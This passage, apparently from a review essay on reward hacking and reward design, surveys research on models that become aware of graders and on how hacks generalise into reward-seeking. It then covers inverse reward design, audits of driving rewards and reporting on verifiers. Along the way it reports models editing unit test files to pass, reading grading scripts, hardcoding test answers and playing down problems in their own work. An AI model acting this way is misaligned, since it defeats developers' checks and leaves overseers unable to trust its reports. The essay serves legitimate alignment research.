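Evidence from inside other models supports this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

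The o3 results give the 2022 argument narrower support. They bear mostly on its first and third premises, because they show that a model can distinguish the grader's approval from what its developers want, and doesn't dismiss that approval as a goal. But the researchers set up the conflict between the two themselves. No checkpoint discovered it by experiment or had to plan over a long period to secure anything. A grader that rewards single quotation marks is also more like a judge with odd tastes than like Cohen's camera, because a model that writes to suit it isn't tampering with the measurement.

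The o3 checkpoints came closer to Cohen's scenario when they looked for and read the grading script, which they did in up to a third of attempts on tests designed to draw out such behaviour. None of these experiments test the fifth and sixth premises, and reading a script is far from enough to establish them.

### From hacking to reward-seeking

A model can learn a simple trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without any general interest in its grader. Whether such tricks lead to a broader interest in the grader is important because the earlier experiments on faulty checkers and open graders show how readily models learn them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* adds four training games with deliberate loopholes, including one for reward tampering, and finds that models often learned to exploit them without being told to.

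In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that hacking can spread beyond the tasks where models learned it. As Højmark and colleagues summarise the work, training that rewarded overt hacks made models behave worse on prompts unlike those they had trained on. Their explanation is that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. A partial remedy called inoculation prompting supports this reading. During training, the developer tells the model that the hack is acceptable, so using it no longer defies anyone. The hack earns the same reward either way, yet less of the bad behaviour spreads. Later work found that this remedy can leave undesirable behaviour behind.

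The planted-belief method gives a more direct test of the same idea. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the unit test files. Højmark and colleagues gave these models and the unmodified originals the documents about coding style, which don't mention hacks. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building a list was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the trained version. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points for the original and 15 for the trained version. Redwood's researchers had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b picked up the hacking faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about reward more openly.

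Learning only to edit test files would not explain a change in how a model builds lists, so the size of the effect in gpt-oss-120b suggests that it had learned something general about satisfying graders. The weaker effect in Kimi may mean that it learned a narrower trick, or only that documents about OpenAI's grader had less influence on a model from another company.

These results also suggest how ordinary training might resolve Cohen's ambiguity. As long as the reward tracks the task, the message and the referent can't be told apart. Each time a flawed check rewards work that the model can tell is wrong, training in effect runs the sheet-of-paper experiment without the model having to set it up, and strengthens whatever reasoning led the model to follow the check rather than the task. This doesn't require long-term planning or curiosity, so it could happen in systems that don't meet the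 second premise.

### Why varied training might favour it

Training strengthens whatever earns reward, and many habits do. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a deliberately simple mathematical model, asks when reasoning about the grader would win out over ordinary habits suited to each task. It sorts a model's attempts into two kinds, those that involve such reasoning and those that don't. A stripped-down version conveys the idea. If *p* is the share of attempts that reason about the grader, and s₁ and s₀ are the average rewards with and without that reasoning, then

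d/dt log[p/(1 − p)] = s₁ − s₀

Suppose that reasoning about the grader initially appears in one attempt per thousand, and that those attempts earn 0.2 points more than the rest. As the model gets better at the task itself, this advantage shrinks by 10 per cent per unit of time. The log-odds of such reasoning then rise by 0.2/0.1 = 2 in total, and its share of attempts levels off at about 0.7 per cent, because the advantage disappears before reward-seeking can become common.

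Now suppose the model trains on 100 different tasks, and each lesson about graders carries over at a tenth of its strength to the other 99. Reward-seeking then grows 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as fast. If ordinary skills must still be learned task by task, the log-odds rise by nearly 22, and the model ends up reasoning about the grader in almost every attempt.

The result depends on how well reward-seeking transfers between tasks compared with other skills. If ordinary skills transferred just as well, the advantage would also vanish 10.9 times as fast, and the variety of tasks would make no difference in this simplified version. In the essay's own simulations, where tasks differ in how much they resemble one another, variety made reward-seeking more likely as long as it transferred no worse than other skills and had an advantage on average. The essay describes several of its assumptions as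 unrealistic, including a clean division of attempts into two kinds. A reader objected that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training favours general skills, and a developer would hope that most of them are, like arithmetic, unrelated to seeking reward.

In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper sets out a formal framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more or less common, and tests it on real training runs. If varied training does favour reward-seeking, as *Physics of RL* suggests, then adding new kinds of task, a standard remedy for a bad proxy, may backfire. New tasks expose an agent that has learned to run right, because the coin will eventually be on the left, but a reward-seeker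 that correctly guesses what the grader rewards will pass them all.

Training could also favour targets other than reward in this way. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that would do equally well in training, with nothing to set it apart from the others. A second Redwood essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, describes much of current models' misbehaviour, such as hardcoding the answers to tests or playing down problems in their own work, as a rough form of these motives, though it says the pattern is still somewhat incoherent.

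Another comment on *Physics of RL* considers two versions of Silver and Sutton's fitness assistant. One might seize its own reward signal, as Cohen fears. The other might optimize heart rate, sleep and steps rather than the signal itself, and force its user to exercise for ever. The essay's author replied that the model isn't meant to separate good outcomes from bad ones, and that a reward-seeker could also behave exactly as intended. Preventing an agent from mistaking the message for the referent would stop the first assistant but not the second, because that one has correctly learned a referent that its designer chose badly.

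## Inferring the intended outcome and auditing the reward

A designer who rewards a fitness assistant for the user's step count probably wants the user to walk more, even though step count is a poor definition of fitness. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposed that an agent treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wants. A developer can also check the reward itself, before or during training, without changing the agent.

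### The written reward as evidence

A designer usually writes a reward with particular situations in mind and adjusts it until the agent behaves well in them. The reward is therefore much better evidence of what she wants in those situations than in others.

Let w* be the intended reward and w̃ the written one, each a list of weights on features such as the number of grass cells the agent crosses. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer writes w̃ with probability

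P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

The product w*·φ̃ is what the resulting behaviour is really worth to her. The number β measures her skill. At β = 0 she picks a reward at random, and at a high β she nearly always picks the one that works best in training. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intended reward:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

Z(w*) sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written. Without it, an intended reward that gave high scores to all behaviour would look likely no matter which reward she wrote.

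### Terrain that was absent from training

In the paper's example, a designer trains a robot to reach a target over dirt and grass, and the robot later meets lava, which she had not considered. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the inference. In training, the robot can cross either six cells of dirt or four of grass. The penalty for dirt is 1 point per cell. The designer can set the penalty for grass at 1 or 3 points per cell, and she chooses 3, so the robot takes the dirt route. Her reward gives any other terrain the same penalty as dirt.

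If her true penalty for grass is 3 points per cell, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −12. With β = 1, the chance that she writes the higher penalty is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹²), or 99.8 per cent. If her true penalty is only 1 point per cell, the grass route is worth −4, and the chance falls to 12 per cent. A robot that began with even odds should now be 89 per cent sure that she minds the grass.

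Training gives the robot no evidence about the new terrain, because no training route crossed it. Suppose the robot thinks a cell of this terrain is equally likely to be worth −10 (lava) or +8 (treasure). The written reward is equally likely in either case, so it doesn't change the odds. The robot must now choose between a route that crosses four cells of dirt and one cell of the new terrain, and a detour that crosses eight cells of dirt.

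| Route | Written reward | If lava | If treasure | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the new terrain | −5 | −14 | +4 | −5 | −14 |
| Around it | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that takes the reward literally walks across the terrain. So does one that maximises the average of the possible rewards, because averaging discards the inferred uncertainty about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. The detour saves 6 points if the terrain is lava and loses 12 if it is treasure.

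Comparing worst cases also requires a common zero point. The candidates in this example all agree about dirt, but in general one may score everything lower than another. A very uncertain robot stays where it is if the zero is its starting position, and falls back on its typical training behaviour if that is the zero. The training baseline worked best in the paper's tests, where the new maps closely resembled the training maps.

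In the simulations, lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps and none of the training maps. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava when the terrain types were easy to tell apart. It also avoided lava when it received only 50 raw sensor readings per cell, none of which stood for lava. It did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that had to label every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

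### What the inference requires

The candidate rewards must include one close to the intended reward. If the robot's features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum of them would capture what the designer wants, and the inference would give a wrong answer. The formula also treats the designer's mistakes as independent, although real designers may share a bias. The experiments used a simulated designer and no human subjects.

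Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that the inference also requires the written reward to produce nearly optimal behaviour in training. If the cleaning robot had learned during training to push dust under the sofa, the inference would count hidden dust as evidence of what the owner wants.

According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a test of an agent should not judge the result by beliefs that the designer built into the agent, because those beliefs are part of the design being tested. For example, a robot whose list of possibilities left out lava would look perfectly safe if judged by its own beliefs.

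### Later methods

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that a robot would eventually have to ask its designer questions, because a cautious robot avoids "a giant pot of gold" as well as lava. *Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), gives a method for choosing those questions. In their example, Alice adjusts a flight-booking assistant until it picks the right flight from a training list. She would pay $3 to avoid an overnight flight but forgets to say so, because the assistant never wrongly picks one. With this method, she chooses between two rewards, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Her choice of the $8 flight reveals a preference that her original reward left out.

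In simulations, even small questions chosen at random gave better results than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and well-chosen questions did even better. The simulated designers answered according to the same formula that the method used to interpret their answers, which made the method's task easier than it would be with people.

Other work changes what the designer has to write. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets her write a separate reward for each training environment and combines them as independent pieces of evidence. It then plans with the average, which loses the caution about lava. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for new driving situations that would reveal the most about what the designer wants. When experts revised their rewards for these situations, the revised rewards failed fewer driving tests.

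Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the worst-case planning but do without a model of the designer. Like *Correlated Proxies*, they assume only that the true reward has a correlation ρ with the proxy under an existing policy. If *g* is the gain in proxy reward and both rewards are in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ ρg − √((1 − ρ²)(χ² − g²))

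where χ² is the same measure of drift as before. With ρ = 0.9 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of 0.9, compared with about 0.6 under the earlier bound. At χ² = 10, the new bound guarantees no improvement either. The new guarantee covers only situations that the old policy visited. Anywhere else the true reward could be arbitrarily bad, as with the lava. In five simulated tasks, the resulting policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with the earlier method. The designer still has to choose ρ, and a low value makes the agent safer but gets less out of a good proxy.

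Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues drop the assumption that the written reward works in training, and learn a correction to add to it. People compare behaviour trained on the current reward with behaviour from a reference policy. The correction is designed to leave the written reward unchanged where it ranks a pair correctly, and otherwise to favour lowering the score of the worse behaviour, assuming that designers mostly err by scoring bad behaviour too highly. On a set of reward-hacking tasks, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, though a simulated person made the comparisons.

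### Checks on hand-written rewards

Comparing behaviours can also expose a bad reward before anyone trains on it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to drive cars and proposes eight checks for bad rewards.

| Check | Example of a failure in driving |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a method instead of a result? | Points for staying in the centre of the lane |
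| Does it rank outcomes as people do? | A crash scores higher than staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | It favours driving even if crashes are frequent |
| Can the agent exploit a loophole? | Driving in circles to collect progress points |
| Does it leave something out? | Passenger comfort |
| Does it count something twice? | Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs |
| Did the designer tune it by trial and error? | Changing weights until one algorithm drives well |
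| Is the task description incomplete? | No stated discount factor |

Failing any of the first four checks means that the reward has a fault, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

The ranking check needs no training. Nine of the rewards contained enough detail to compare a drive that crashes halfway with a car that stays parked, and seven gave the crash the higher score. Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* shows how this happens. Four steps of progress earn a point each and the crash loses one, for a total of +3, while the parked car gets 0.

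A reward can rank the possible outcomes correctly and still accept too much risk. Another example in the lecture gives 10 points for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The expected score is zero when five trips in six succeed, so driving scores better than staying parked whenever fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. If trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, the break-even rate is one crash every 55 kilometres. Knox and colleagues did the same calculation for the published rewards. All nine, one of which was for a racing game, allowed a higher crash rate than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest allowed a rate 2,000 times as high as that estimate.

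A large crash penalty may stop a learner from moving at all, and a designer might use this to justify a small one. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can instead start training from a competent policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves.

Most designers develop rewards by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had used it, as had 92 per cent of 24 experts in a separate survey. It probably catches obvious loopholes, but the finished reward may suit only the algorithm the designer tested. Checking also takes human effort, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody can manually rule out every undesired behaviour in a domain as complex as driving.

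### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

The ranking check gives only a pass or a fail. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned it into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks several behaviours, the reward ranks the same ones by expected return, and the coefficient measures how far the two rankings agree:

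σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score ranges from −1 to 1.

The driving reward gives 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option, with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a crash, has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Rescaling the reward or adding a potential-based bonus doesn't change the score, provided the behaviours share the same starting conditions. But the coefficient counts every disagreement equally, so a reward whose only mistake was to misorder two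 nearly identical safe drives would also score 0.67.

Eleven practitioners tried the coefficient on a small grid world where an agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They repeatedly chose between two rewards using an expert's ranking of 12 behaviours.

| Help given | Chose the reward that trained better agents | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and ranking only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Coefficient added | 93% | 1.96 |
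| Coefficient and a chart added | 95% | 1.83 |

The differences in time taken were not statistically significant. The "expert" ranking came from the task's measure of success, which also determined the right choices. The study therefore shows that practitioners can use a correct ranking well, but not that experts can supply one.

In a follow-up with real human judgements and a harder task, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander. Landers trained on these rewards reached the pad 63 per cent of the time when the designers had seen the coefficient and 20 per cent when they had not. With five or six people in each group, the size of that gap is very uncertain. Even with the coefficient, designers adjusted their weights 44 times on average, so the researchers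 also turned it into a training objective for learning a reward directly from comparisons. On three standard control tasks, the new objective matched or beat the usual one.

The coefficient needs enough comparisons to be reliable. In the grid world, scores based on 12 behaviours, which make 66 pairs, closely tracked scores based on 1,200. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used the coefficient to discard unpromising rewards that a language model had written for a racing game. It needed about 100 comparisons to predict comfortably above chance which rewards would train better drivers. Their main experiment collected only ten comparisons per round for at most four rounds, so they doubt that the filter helped much.

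### What to report about a verifier

Checking a verifier before training is not enough, because training changes the answers it has to judge. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates separately, measured on outputs from the model being trained, at the start and end of training. Developers also need these rates to correct the rewards for random errors.

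The false-positive rate becomes harder to estimate as the model improves. If 95 per cent of its outputs are right, a random sample of 200 contains only about ten wrong ones. A verifier that accepts two of those ten could have an actual false-positive rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

Gupta and Joshi also ask for a trusted score beside the training reward. In one experiment they describe, models had to find the rule behind a set of labelled examples, but the checker tested only the labels. The models learned to list the labels without finding the rule. From about step 250, the training reward kept rising while the trusted score stalled. In another experiment, the trusted score itself failed because the trained model's outputs fooled the stronger judge meant to provide it.

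Third, they ask for results from more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, the family whose mathematics scores rose even when the rewards were random. They therefore also recommend a comparison run with random rewards, and tests newer than the model.

### Mistaken specifications and mistaken verdicts

The medical rubric described earlier gave full marks to an answer that added a dangerous suggestion. That mistake is in the specification, so a better grader can't correct it, and somebody has to rewrite the rubric. But if a grader awards the points for stating the dose to an answer that never mentions one, the mistake is in the grading, and a better grader would fix it. In the notation used for the cleaning robot, the points wrongly awarded for the dose add to m − p, and the rubric's failure to penalize the dangerous suggestion adds to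 p − r*.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues that found both kinds of error. When a weak judge graded medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that it had credited wrongly grew from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With a strong judge, that share did not grow. Yet judges working without the rubric still preferred the base model's answers on 78.4 per cent of prompts. Those judges may have had biases, but the result suggests that the rubric was rewarding the wrong things. Better rubrics can help. In another study, models trained on rubrics written with a reference answer scored 35.9 on a health benchmark, against 32.0 for models trained on rubrics written without one.

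To find out which kind of error they have, developers can ask a trusted grader to apply the same rubric to a sample of outputs. If its scores differ from the training reward, the original verdicts were wrong. Developers can then ask experts to judge the same outputs without the rubric. If the experts disagree with the trusted grader, the rubric is probably at fault. Developers would miss the dangerous suggestion if they used only the trusted grader, because it and the original grader would both give the answer full marks.
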